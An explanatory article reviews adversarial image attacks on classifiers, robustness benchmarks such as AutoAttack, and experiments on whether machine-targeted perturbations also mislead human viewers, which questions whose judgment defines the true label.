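# Whose judgment sets the true label when adversarial images also mislead people

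## What is an adversarial image, and where does its "true label" come from?

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately altered, usually only slightly, to make an image-recognition program give a wrong answer. In the best-known case, a program recognised a photograph as a panda, then labelled it a gibbon after a change too faint to see. The term dates from 2013. Some researchers study these images for security, because recognition programs are now used in cars and face-scanning systems that people have reasons to deceive. Others care more about the errors themselves, because a program that mistakes a panda for a gibbon after an invisible change has not learned to recognise pandas the way people do.

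Almost all research on adversarial images takes the true label from the picture before it was altered. If people labelled the original a panda, "panda" remains the correct answer afterwards. This is hard to dispute when the change is invisible. But some alterations that researchers computed to mislead machines also shift what people report seeing, and for those images somebody has to decide whether the original label still holds, and on whose authority.

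### Classifiers, perturbations and budgets

A classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. It receives the image as numbers, one for the strength of each primary colour at each pixel, so a classifier is a function $f$ from lists of pixel values to labels. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts a network's millions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the labels that people gave to a large set of training images. The loss measures the network's error. It is low when the network puts high confidence on the given label and high when it does not.

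Two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, come up often. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny photographs, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as cat, horse and ship. ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes, many of them very specific.

The perturbation, $\delta$, is the change added pixel by pixel to the original image, $x$, to produce the altered image, $x+\delta$. Researchers cap the size of the perturbation with a budget, $\varepsilon$, and what the cap permits depends on how they measure size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, so capping it limits the overall change across the image.

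The two caps allow different kinds of changes. Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The usual L-infinity cap for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets all 3,072 values in an image move by up to eight steps at once. The usual L2 cap is 0.5, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. Under that cap, an attacker could move a single value by half its range, but could not move all 3,072 values by eight steps, because that perturbation has an L2 size of about 1.74.

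### How an attack finds a perturbation

Random changes to an image do surprisingly little harm to a neural network's accuracy. The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In that paper, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, yet the networks still classified about half correctly. The networks misclassified every digit when the perturbations were chosen to cause errors, even though these were less than a tenth the size of the random noise.

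The choosing relies on the gradient of the loss, a list that gives, for each pixel value, whether nudging it upwards would raise or lower the loss and how steeply. Training uses gradients to adjust the parameters so that the loss falls. An attack holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels so that the loss rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

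$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the parameters and $y$ the label of the original image. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient, so every pixel value moves by the full budget in whichever direction increases the loss. Each change barely affects the sums that the network computes internally, but thousands of changes pushing the same way add up, while the L-infinity size stays at $\varepsilon$ no matter how many pixels there are. They demonstrated this with the panda image.

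Stronger attacks repeat the step. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and brings any pixel value that has moved outside the budget back within it. An attack is untargeted if the attacker accepts any wrong label, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat.

These recipes need the network's parameters. An attacker who lacks them can compute the perturbation on another network, and it will often mislead the target network too, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found that a fair share of their images also misled networks with a different design, or networks trained on entirely different examples. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on openly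 available models and misled five recent commercial systems in about two thirds of attempts. Nobody can compute a gradient through a person's visual system, so a perturbation computed on a network can mislead a person only by transfer.

### Adversarial training and the standard test

The main defence is to attack the network while it is still learning and train it on the results. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this adversarial training as one optimisation nested inside another:

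$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part finds, for each training image, the perturbation within the budget that does the most damage. The outer part adjusts the parameters to make that damage small on average. If this works, the model is robust, meaning that no perturbation within the budget changes its answer. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried an early version on handwritten digits and cut the error under their one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Photographs were harder, and the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained got 46% right against their strongest attacks.

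For some years it was hard to tell good defences from bad ones because many researchers tested their own defences with attacks that were too weak or badly tuned. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, addressed this with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step size and use different losses. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, and the fourth uses only the model's outputs, without gradients. The attacks run in sequence, each trying only the images that the earlier ones failed on, and the model fails on an image if any attack succeeds. When Croce and Hein retested more than 50 published models, accuracy was nearly always lower than originally reported, and for 13 models it was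 lower by more than 10%.

They offered AutoAttack as a minimal test, and it has become the standard one. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard that ranks models by their AutoAttack results at fixed budgets: 8/255 or an L2 size of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 on ImageNet. Papers on new training methods still report AutoAttack results, as *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) does at 8/255. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the top model on the CIFAR-10 list at that budget classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack. For the top ImageNet model, the figures are 78.80% and 62.12%. Under attack, the top CIFAR-10 model's answer therefore differs from the assigned label on about a quarter of the test images, though whether all of those answers are mistakes depends on what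 counts as the right answer.

### The label that nobody checks again

The share of images lost is called the robust error. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define it as an expected worst case over the budget, which with one annotation added reads:

$$\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\big\{f(x+\delta)\neq \underbrace{y}_{\text{label of } x}\big\}\Big]$$

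The expression in brackets equals 1 if any perturbation within the budget makes the classifier's answer differ from $y$, and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the test images gives the error. The classifier receives $x+\delta$, but $y$ is the label of $x$.

In tests such as those using AutoAttack, an adversarial image is an altered photograph that by convention keeps the original's label, called the source label. For example, someone labelled a CIFAR-10 photograph "horse" when the dataset was assembled. AutoAttack alters the photograph, the network classifies it as "dog", and a program records an error because "dog" does not match the stored label. Nobody looks at the altered picture. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this in 2014. They likened adversarial training to a learner that can request labels for new points, except that a heuristic that "copies labels from nearby points" replaces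 the human labeller.

The heuristic replaces what Tramèr and colleagues call the oracle. The oracle $\mathcal{O}$ gives every possible image its true label, or the mark $\bot$ if the image has no proper label (a scrawl that is not any digit, say). They have human labelling in mind, though the mathematics would work just as well with some other authority. With access to an oracle, one could use the broadest definition, under which an adversarial image is any image $x^*$ that someone has made so that $f(x^*)\neq\mathcal{O}(x^*)$.

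That is the ideal definition, but nobody can apply it at scale. One of AutoAttack's four components may try 5,000 versions of a single photograph, too many for a panel of people to label. Researchers therefore restrict attackers to small perturbations and assume that $\mathcal{O}(x+\delta)=\mathcal{O}(x)=y$ for all of them.

Whether the assumption holds depends on the size of the budget. Szegedy and colleagues simply wrote that a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". Goodfellow and colleagues gave an argument for the tiniest perturbations: if a change is smaller than the precision with which the camera or the file records a pixel, it makes no sense to treat the two images differently. That argument roughly covers the panda, where the change was about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can hold, but it does not cover a change of eight steps. For budgets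 of that size, Croce and colleagues rely on thresholds from earlier literature, "chosen such that the true label should stay the same". The word "should" expresses a design aim, which is hard to meet because the label has to stay the same under every perturbation within the budget, including the very unusual ones that an attack finds. Showing that a horse still looks like a horse under random eight-step noise would therefore be weak evidence that the aim had been met.

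### Mistakes and opinions

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) describes an adversarial image as one meant to cause a mistake, and distinguishes a mistake from a departure from human opinion. It therefore rejects defining adversarial images as those on which machines and people disagree. Its example is a program that judges whether a number is prime. Many people in a hurry would call 91 prime, although it is 7 times 13, so a program that answered "not prime" would be right even though it disagreed with them. If human opinion were the standard by definition, people could not be wrong, and nobody could make an adversarial image for them.

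The perturbation also doesn't have to be imperceptible. In their main comparison, Elsayed and colleagues changed pixel values by up to 32 steps out of 255, which viewers could notice on the screen. Requiring invisibility would again rule out misleading people by definition, because an image that changes a person's answer has changed what that person perceives. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reaches a similarly broad definition from a security perspective. For example, someone who streams a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter doesn't need to hide the alterations from viewers, who want the stream to get through and will tolerate a lot of distortion as long as they can follow the fight.

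Unlike a claim about numbers, however, a picture's label can't be proved. Elsayed and colleagues concede that a perturbed photograph probably no longer corresponds to any real scene, and that it is philosophically hard to define the real class of an object that never existed. They use the source photograph's label and assume that their perturbations are too small to change the true class. The definition is odd because it separates truth from human opinion but then treats a human opinion about the original photograph as the truth.

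### Putting the question to people

With time to look, people label familiar objects so reliably that a weak influence on their answers would not show. Experimenters therefore often use time-limited observers, who see each image for a fraction of a second. In the set-up that Elsayed and colleagues used, the viewer looked at a cross in the middle of the screen, the image appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, and ten high-contrast random patterns followed for 20 milliseconds each. These patterns, called masks, cut short the processing that would otherwise continue after the image has gone.

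The viewer then made a forced choice by pressing one of two buttons, such as cat or dog. There was no button for "neither" or "not sure", so a viewer with only a faint impression still had to choose, and over many trials a slight bias becomes countable. The brief display also leaves little time for feedback between brain areas, which the tested networks lack, so it probably makes the comparison with them closer. The brief display and forced choice make a small influence detectable, but they also make the answer a poor guide to what the viewer would say after a proper look.

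Suppose an attack changes a network's answer from "horse" to "dog", and people who see the altered picture also say "dog". The standard test still counts the network's answer as an error. The people may have made the same mistake as the network, or they may be right, in which case the test penalizes the network for a correct answer. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) criticizes benchmarks for this second case, where they keep using the original label after it no longer fits the image. The formula for robust error takes the label $y$ as given, so it can't be used to determine which label is correct.

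## Do perturbations made to fool machines also mislead people?

Perturbations made to fool machines also mislead people, but how much depends mostly on the network used to compute them. With perturbations computed on ordinary networks, people make somewhat more errors after a glimpse of the image, and their choices shift very slightly in the intended direction when they compare two images without time pressure. With perturbations from robust models, most people report a different animal from the one in the original photograph, even without time pressure.

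These results support different conclusions. Someone who picks the "more cat-like" of two vase photographs slightly more often than chance hasn't mistaken a vase for a cat. Someone who gives a wrong answer after a glimpse might correct it on a second look. Only a changed answer at ordinary viewing times gives much reason to doubt the source label.

### More errors after a glimpse

Elsayed and colleagues needed perturbations that were unusually likely to transfer to people. They attacked ten networks at once, because earlier work had found that a perturbation that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They also put a simulated retina in front of each network. This layer blurs the image more towards its edges, much as the eye does when looking at the middle of a screen, so the attack could not rely on fine detail that a viewer would not see.

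ImageNet's thousand classes include dog breeds that most people can't name, so the experimenters merged some of the classes into six familiar ones and paired them: dog with cat, spider with snake, and broccoli with cabbage. Each session used one pair. For a photograph of a cat, the attack searched for a perturbation, within the limit of 32 steps, that would make the networks classify it as a dog, and it did the reverse for photographs of dogs. The team also discarded photographs that viewers could have sorted by colour alone, such as pets on large green lawns, which were nearly always dogs. Between 57% and 89% of the attacks succeeded on two networks outside the ensemble, depending on class and condition.

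Thirty-eight people then sorted the images after brief, masked displays. Most did worse on adversarial images than on unaltered ones: 29 of 35 people in the cat–dog sessions, 19 of 24 in the spider–snake sessions and 21 of 32 in the vegetable sessions.

That drop alone means little, because any noise makes a briefly seen picture harder to recognise. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues also turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. This preserved the amount of change and the kind of texture, but the perturbation no longer lined up with what was in the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the two outside networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images. If people were reacting only to noise, they should have found both versions equally hard, but 22 of 35 people in the cat–dog sessions did worse on the adversarial images than on the flipped ones, as did 16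 of 24 with spiders and snakes and 23 of 32 with vegetables. Across all trials, the difference was statistically significant for the cat–dog and vegetable sessions (p < 0.001) and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, put the extra errors at 4 to 9 percentage points. The first of the paper's five experiments is the 2018 experiment, with the same 38 people and the same numbers in each session, and they state where it first appeared. The figure is therefore a better estimate of the original effect rather than a replication.

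Even with the flipped control, a perturbation that lines up with the picture could cause more errors just by hiding useful evidence, such as a cat's ears or whiskers, without adding anything dog-like. Elsayed and colleagues tested this with a "false" condition, in which both available answers are wrong. For example, a viewer choosing between "cat" and "dog" might see an airplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog". Since there is no cat to hide, a perturbation that only damages the picture should leave people choosing "dog" half the time. People chose the targeted class significantly more often than that in all three groups, most strongly with spiders and snakes. The bias was clear in quick answers but not statistically significant in the slowest third.

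So the perturbations did carry some information about the target class that people could pick up. It is less certain how much of the main effect this explains. The false condition used different photographs and a somewhat larger budget, 40 steps instead of 32, and it can't separate errors caused by dog-like features from errors caused by hidden cat features.

### What more time does

Elsayed and colleagues reported that people with unlimited time were not fooled, but their evidence was thin. They compared brief and long viewing for only one photograph, of a spider that hurried viewers often took for a snake, using an email survey of 13 participants. Otherwise, they invited readers to look at the pictures and judge for themselves.

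Veerabadran and colleagues later gave 50 people unlimited time on a cat–dog version of the task. The error rate was 13.5% on adversarial images and 8.9% on the flipped controls. This gap of nearly five points was at the lower end of the range found with brief viewing, so the effect persisted even with extra time. They saw this as a reason for caution about the original experiment because it suggests that perturbations of 32 steps obscure some of what people need to see.

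In an independent test, *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) attacked an ensemble of 14 networks to make human faces look like monkey faces and the reverse. They also tried to turn noise patterns into human faces. People saw each image for 1 to 1.5 seconds, without visual masking, and chose between two answers. The largest perturbations had a mean squared change of 800 across pixels. The square root of that is a typical change of about 28 steps out of 255, which viewers could easily notice. Even at that size, the perturbations from the ensemble were generally ineffective on people.

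This test could easily have missed a shift of a few percentage points, because four or five people judged each image and the experimenters kept only participants who scored above 95% on unaltered pictures. The result is therefore compatible with the small gap in the cat–dog task. Together, the two results suggest that perturbations from ordinary networks rarely change what people call a picture when they have a second to look at it.

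But other perturbations of the same size did mislead people. Yuan and colleagues took an ordinary network and fitted a mapping from its internal features to the recorded responses of 22 face-selective neurons in one monkey. They then searched for small changes to a human face that, according to this fitted model, would make the neurons respond as they normally do to monkey faces. At the largest size, the best version of this method made people answer "monkey" 64% of the time. Blending in the most similar monkey face was significantly less effective. In the two easier directions, however, blending was the best method. It succeeded 77% of the time in making monkey faces look human and 94% of the time in making noise look like a face, which may be due more to how readily people see faces than to anything specific to adversarial images.

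The same study gives a rough comparison of how much an image must change to fool machines and people. The attack on the network ensemble needed a typical change of about 1.5 steps to make half of the human faces register as monkeys. The best method for people needed about 27 steps. Yuan and colleagues point out that this probably exaggerates the difference, because an attacker can optimise directly against a network but can only guess what will fool a person.

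### A slight bias between two images

Veerabadran and colleagues found a way to detect even a weak influence from perturbations. They showed participants two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and left them on the screen until the participant answered. If both pictures show the same vase and the question is which one looks more like a cat, the vase can't help anyone decide because it is equally present in both, so even a faint influence from the perturbations could affect the answer.

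The perturbations came from six networks, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. Standard robustness tests allow 4 or 8 steps. Three experiments used this setup, each with nearly 400 people recruited online. Each experiment had a weakness that another addressed.

In Experiment 2, the attack made one version of a cat photograph more cat-like to the networks and the other version less so. People also chose the first version as the more cat-like one, but an attack might achieve this just by sharpening one picture and blurring the other. Experiment 3 pushed a photograph towards a different class and compared it with the same photograph carrying the mirror image of that perturbation. The noise then matched in amount and texture, although one picture could still look more distorted. A separate check found that the adversarial versions did look more distorted, but that people weren't choosing on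 that basis.

Experiment 4 is the most convincing. The attack pushed one copy of a photograph towards, say, "cat" and another towards "truck". Participants had to pick the more cat-like picture in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Their answers to the two questions differed systematically in the direction the networks predicted. A preference for the sharper or cleaner picture can't explain this, because it would lead people to pick the same copy for both questions. However, the questions sound absurd when both pictures show an omelette, and participants may have interpreted them in different ways.

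Averaged over the four budgets, people chose the predicted picture about 54% of the time in Experiment 2 and about 56% in Experiments 3 and 4, where guessing would give 50%. The bias grew with the budget and was reliable even at the smallest, two steps. At that budget in Experiment 4, people chose the predicted picture on 52% of trials, while a network not used to make the images chose it on 85.3%.

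If we assume that the perturbation determined the choice in some trials and that the rest were random, a rate of 52% means that it determined people's choices in about one trial in 25. It determined the network's choices in about seven in ten. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. When people had to name the object in a single adversarial image, they made relatively few errors, even at 16 steps.

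The effect is real. A few outlier images did not explain it, nor did conspicuous textures in blank areas such as sky, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the data. But the networks were poor at predicting which images would bias people. The image-by-image correlation between people's bias and an outside network's bias was between 0.13 and 0.29.

Veerabadran and colleagues attribute a little of the difference between people and networks to inattention, because a participant who isn't looking will pick the predicted picture half the time. They attribute most of it to how the networks learn and are built. Networks learn from a much narrower range of images than people see, and they learn only to name what is in them, whereas people use vision for many purposes. Typical image classifiers represent depth and the boundaries between objects at best implicitly. In most of them, information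 also flows only from the pixels to the answer, while the visual cortex has many backward and sideways connections. For each of these differences, the paper cites work in which reducing it made networks harder to fool. This makes the explanations plausible, but it doesn't show that the same things protect people.

Both teams worried that someone could use such perturbations to make a politician's photograph look slightly more or less trustworthy. A bias of two points would matter little for one viewer but might add up across millions. However, none of these experiments tested trustworthiness or anything similar, and seeing a faint resemblance to a cat is quite different from changing a political judgement.

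### Perturbations from robust models

The largest effects come from changing how the network used to create the attack is trained. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested adversarial perturbations on monkeys' visual neurons and found the neurons about as sensitive as existing robust networks. Robust networks still give wrong answers when the perturbation is large enough. If the primate visual system is similarly sensitive, people might have the same weak spots, and a robust network might help find them.

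Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this with four versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Because all four shared the same design, a difference in how well their perturbations worked on people would point to the training.

The task was also closer to ordinary viewing than the 2018 one. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, roughly as long as the eye rests on one spot in natural viewing, followed by a blank grey screen instead of masks. The viewer then chose among nine animal groups: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Viewers had no time limit, and the buttons changed places on every trial. The researchers recruited 119 people online.

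With nine options, some wrong answers come from people who have briefly stopped paying attention. To estimate how often this happened, the experimenters mixed in pictures of a blue circle or triangle, which nobody who was looking should get wrong. If a person answers at random on a share $\gamma$ of trials and there are $N$ options, the corrected probability of an answer is

$$p=\frac{\hat p-\gamma/N}{1-\gamma}$$

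where $\hat p$ is the observed probability. The correction was small. The average lapse rate was 4.9%, and for someone at that rate an observed 57.6% becomes 60%.

Gaziv and colleagues first computed untargeted perturbations. With perturbations of L2 size 30 from the model trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the animal in the original photograph. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had almost no effect.

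The supplement to the conference version of the study, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, gives a baseline error rate of 11.6% for people viewing unaltered pictures. Random noise of size 30 raised it only slightly, to 13.4%. The direction of the change, rather than its size, therefore explains nearly all of the effect here.

Targeted perturbations are a harder test, because the attacker has to produce one particular wrong answer out of eight. At the same budget, people gave the intended answer about 60% of the time, against about 11% for guessing. When the experimenters instead mixed in part of a real photograph of the target animal, up to the same L2 size, people's answers stayed at the baseline. So the robust model was not just overlaying a faint image of the target animal.

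The method worked from other starting points too. The success rate was 51% for pictures of the same kinds of animals from a different source and 55% for arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media. It was 70% for pure noise, although the pictures for some target animals often weren't convincing. The model could also combine two animals in one picture, so that people's answers tended to divide between them.

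Adversarial training with a larger budget did not always make a model's perturbations more effective on people. Perturbations from the model trained at a budget of 1 were much less effective than those from the model trained at 3, but the model trained at 10 needed a larger perturbation than the one trained at 3 to cause the same disruption. People were also harder to mislead than the machines, typically requiring about twice the perturbation that would cause the same disruption in a second robust network with the same design and training.

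Gaziv and colleagues report that the results changed little when people saw the pictures for between 100 and 800 milliseconds. This is the main evidence that haste doesn't cause the effect. But the test used untargeted perturbations with a budget of 20, so the headline rates of 90% and 60% apply to a 200-millisecond view. Even 800 milliseconds is less time than most people would take if they had any doubt about a picture.

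### How large a budget of 30 is

The number 30 looks alarming next to the L2 budget of 0.5 in the standard CIFAR-10 test, but the two apply to images of very different sizes. Gaziv and colleagues used pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1. If the perturbation were spread evenly, each value would change by

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\approx\frac{30}{388}\approx 0.077$$

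or about 20 steps out of 255. In practice, some values change by much more and many by less. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 works out at about 2.3 steps in the same way. For comparison, the median L2 distance between two natural photographs in the experiment was about 132, so a budget of 30 covers less than a quarter of the way from one picture to another.

The table uses this conversion to compare the main results. "Up to" gives the most that any pixel value could change, and "typical" gives the change per pixel value if the total change were spread evenly.

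| Study | Source of the perturbation | Change, in steps of 255 | Viewing time | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Ten ordinary networks | Up to 32 | 63–71 ms, then masks | Two answers | 4 to 9 points more errors than with flipped perturbations |
| Yuan and colleagues | 14 ordinary networks | Typical 28 | 1–1.5 s | Two answers | Little or no effect |
| Yuan and colleagues | Network fitted to monkey neurons | Typical 28 | 1–1.5 s | Two answers | 64% chose "monkey" for a human face |
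| Veerabadran and colleagues | Six ordinary networks | Up to 2 | No limit | Two images | 52% chose the predicted image (chance 50%) |
| Gaziv and colleagues | Robust model | Typical 20 | 200 ms, no masks | Nine answers | 60% chose the target (chance 11%) |

The largest perturbations in the table had the least effect on people's answers when they came from ordinary networks and people had time to look. Perturbations from a robust model were typically smaller, yet they changed most answers. The tasks and pictures differ too much to compare the rows fairly, but Gaziv and colleagues compared the two kinds of model directly, using the same photographs and perturbation budgets, and found the same pattern.

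Standard benchmarks use much smaller perturbations. The ImageNet test at 4 steps permits an L2 size of at most about 6 on pictures of these dimensions, a fifth of the budget behind the 90% figure. That figure therefore doesn't show that nine in ten benchmark images mislead people. For perturbations from ordinary networks at benchmark budgets, these experiments establish only the slight bias between paired images.

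### Work since 2023

The 90% and 60% figures come from one laboratory and, for the most part, from one network design. Later studies have used perturbations from robust models for other purposes. *L-WISE* (2024) describes a way to help people learn unfamiliar visual categories by using a robust model to enhance the training pictures, strongly at first and then less and less. Learners became significantly more accurate on unmodified test pictures and finished training sooner. The method also selected easier pictures for the early trials, so the perturbations may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the improvement on unmodified pictures would be hard to explain if the enhancements had only taught learners to recognise artefacts.

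A robust model can evidently find changes that people follow, as Gaziv and colleagues showed, yet fail to predict what people will say when another robust model disagrees with it. In the more recent *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), 60 participants judged 1,008 images on which pairs of robust models made opposing predictions. Each participant chose between the two predicted labels without knowing where they came from. All four models behind the images agreed with the participants at close to chance rates.

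### Why people are susceptible at all

Elsayed and colleagues suggested that time matters because of feedback. Backward and sideways connections in the visual system can refine its initial response, but a brief, masked display leaves little time for this.

They saw two ways this could explain why people with more time weren't fooled. Feedback might make people fundamentally harder to mislead, or it might leave them just as vulnerable but to different perturbations, which an attack on a network without feedback would fail to find.

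Later results don't fit either version well. Perturbations made with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 misled people at natural viewing times, even though the network has no feedback connections. Longer viewing also didn't protect people in that experiment, but this evidence is weaker than it seems. Gaziv and colleagues used no masks, and the brain can keep processing an unmasked picture after it disappears, so even the 100-millisecond condition probably left time for feedback.

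Yuan and colleagues have more direct evidence from the monkeys. If the first sweep of signals were easy to fool and feedback then corrected the error, perturbations from ordinary networks should affect neurons most at the beginning of their response. The recordings showed no consistent sign of this. They came from two animals looking at faces, so they don't show what happens in people looking at cats or snakes, but they are evidence against the simplest form of the explanation.

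Veerabadran and colleagues prefer an explanation based on the images. Natural pictures have regularities well beyond average brightness or colour. Edges tend to continue along a contour, for example, and certain textures tend to occur together on certain objects. Networks learn these patterns because they help to predict labels. People may be sensitive to many of the same patterns, without being aware of it, because the world they see contains them too. A perturbation that adds a trace of the patterns typical of cats would then push both networks and people towards answering "cat".

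Their main argument for this is that the network's design seems to matter little. They compared convolutional networks, which process images through small neighbouring regions and borrow several features from the visual cortex, with self-attention networks, which relate distant parts of an image directly and are not based on biology. Both had an accuracy of about 86% on ImageNet. Perturbations from both also biased people in the predicted direction, at rates of 51.5% for the convolutional networks and 52.5% for the self-attention ones, a difference that could have been chance. If a resemblance to the brain's wiring were responsible, perturbations from the convolutional networks should have biased people more.

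The findings on the retina layer support the same conclusion. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues suspected that the layer was important for transfer to people, partly because one altered cat photograph looked less like a dog when they left the layer out. In the later experiments, the team could not detect a reliable increase in the bias from including it.

Experiment 5 directly compared convolutional and self-attention networks. Each kind of network was used to perturb the same photograph towards the same class, with a budget of 16, and people chose the version that looked more like that class. They picked the self-attention version on a little over 60% of trials. Perturbations from the self-attention networks contained more edges and often followed contours already in the photograph. People's choices correlated with the difference in edge strength, but only weakly (0.16). The self-attention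 networks also relied somewhat more on shape than the convolutional ones, as people do.

This fits the idea that shared sensitivity to shape makes a perturbation more effective on people. But Experiment 5 had no equivalent of the switch between "cat" and "truck" questions. People might have chosen the picture with clearer structure whatever the target class was, in which case the result would reflect their response to edges more than any resemblance to a cat.

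Shared statistics alone can't explain why adversarial training makes so much difference, since the ordinary and robust versions of ResNet-50 learned from the same photographs. A likely explanation is that ordinary networks also use patterns that help predict the label in a set of photographs but have little to do with what makes something a dog. Many of these patterns are so faint that a tiny perturbation can reverse them. Adversarial training penalises a network for depending on them, which leaves it with larger and more stable features. An attack then has to change those features to change the answer, and people notice changes such as a muzzle becoming a beak.

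McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard...*, found a similar division in models that predict human brain activity. They fitted networks to scans of brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes in four people, then looked for small perturbations that would change the predicted response. Ordinary networks predicted the scans well but were very sensitive to changes people could not see, and a perturbation that worked on one network often failed on another. Perturbations from robust networks carried over between models and changed the pictures in meaningful ways. All the responses to the perturbed images were predictions that have yet to be tested in real brains.

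Some of that testing has begun in monkeys. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used a robust network to design perturbations to raise the activity of chosen recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, without affecting nearby sites. In one example, a site that fired between 54 and 294 times a second for ordinary photographs averaged 514 for the perturbed versions. The side effects on other sites were generally much smaller than the intended effect, although the control was less precise than the network predicted.

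Those perturbed photographs looked almost the same as the originals to the researchers, but the experiment did not test what the monkeys perceived. The researchers suggest that many different states of the inferior temporal cortex may correspond to much the same percept. If so, a perturbation can push neurons far outside their normal range without changing what an animal or a person would report seeing, and recordings from neurons can't replace asking the viewer.

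## Does the answer depend on how people are asked?

People's answers depend heavily on the question. Suppose an attack has altered a photograph of a vase so that a network classifies it as a cat. Asked "What is this?", nearly every viewer will say a vase. Asked "Is this a cat or a dog?", the viewer has to pick one, and a faint cat-like texture might decide it. "Which picture is more cat-like?" requires comparing two copies of the photograph, and in the paired-image experiments people's choices matched the networks' slightly more often than chance would predict. "What would a machine say?" encourages the viewer to ignore the vase and look for whatever could have misled the machine.

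The same person could say "vase" when asked what the picture is, but "cat" when asked to choose between "cat" and "dog". They could also pick the altered copy as the more cat-like and guess that a machine would say "cat", all without believing that the picture shows a cat. An experimenter could therefore record either "vase" or "cat" as the human label, depending on the question.

Psychologists have argued since 2019 about which of these questions reveals how people see. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone mostly asked people what a machine would say, and reported that people and machines agree far more than previously assumed. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers disputed this in *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (2019). Their fuller reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), reanalysed the original data and added five experiments.

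### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone told participants about a machine that looks at pictures and names them, sometimes with surprising answers. They saw pictures that had produced surprising answers and guessed what the machine had called them. Each picture stayed on the screen until the participant responded.

Five of the eight experiments used fooling images, which, unlike the altered photographs discussed so far, don't start from a photograph. An algorithm generates a pattern and keeps changing it until a network classifies it with high confidence as a familiar object. One round golden blob was classified as a bagel, and a pattern with rows of red cross-hatching as a baseball. Some fooling images look like coloured television static. Fooling images have no source label, so people have no original object to name.

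The other experiments used handwritten digits with some pixels altered, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with a misleading surface texture. Each experiment recruited 200 people, except the last, which recruited 400.

The table gives two measures of agreement. The first is the share of participants who matched the machine more often than they would have by guessing, which Zhou and Firestone reported for every experiment. The second is the average share of pictures on which a participant matched the machine. Zhou and Firestone reported this average only for the first experiment, and Dujmović and colleagues calculated it for the rest.

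| Pictures | Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 fooling images | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| The same 48 | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| The same 48 | Guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| The same 48 | "What is this?", with the same 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| 8 static-like images | Find the image that fits a label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
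| 100 altered digits | Guess the machine's answer from nine digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
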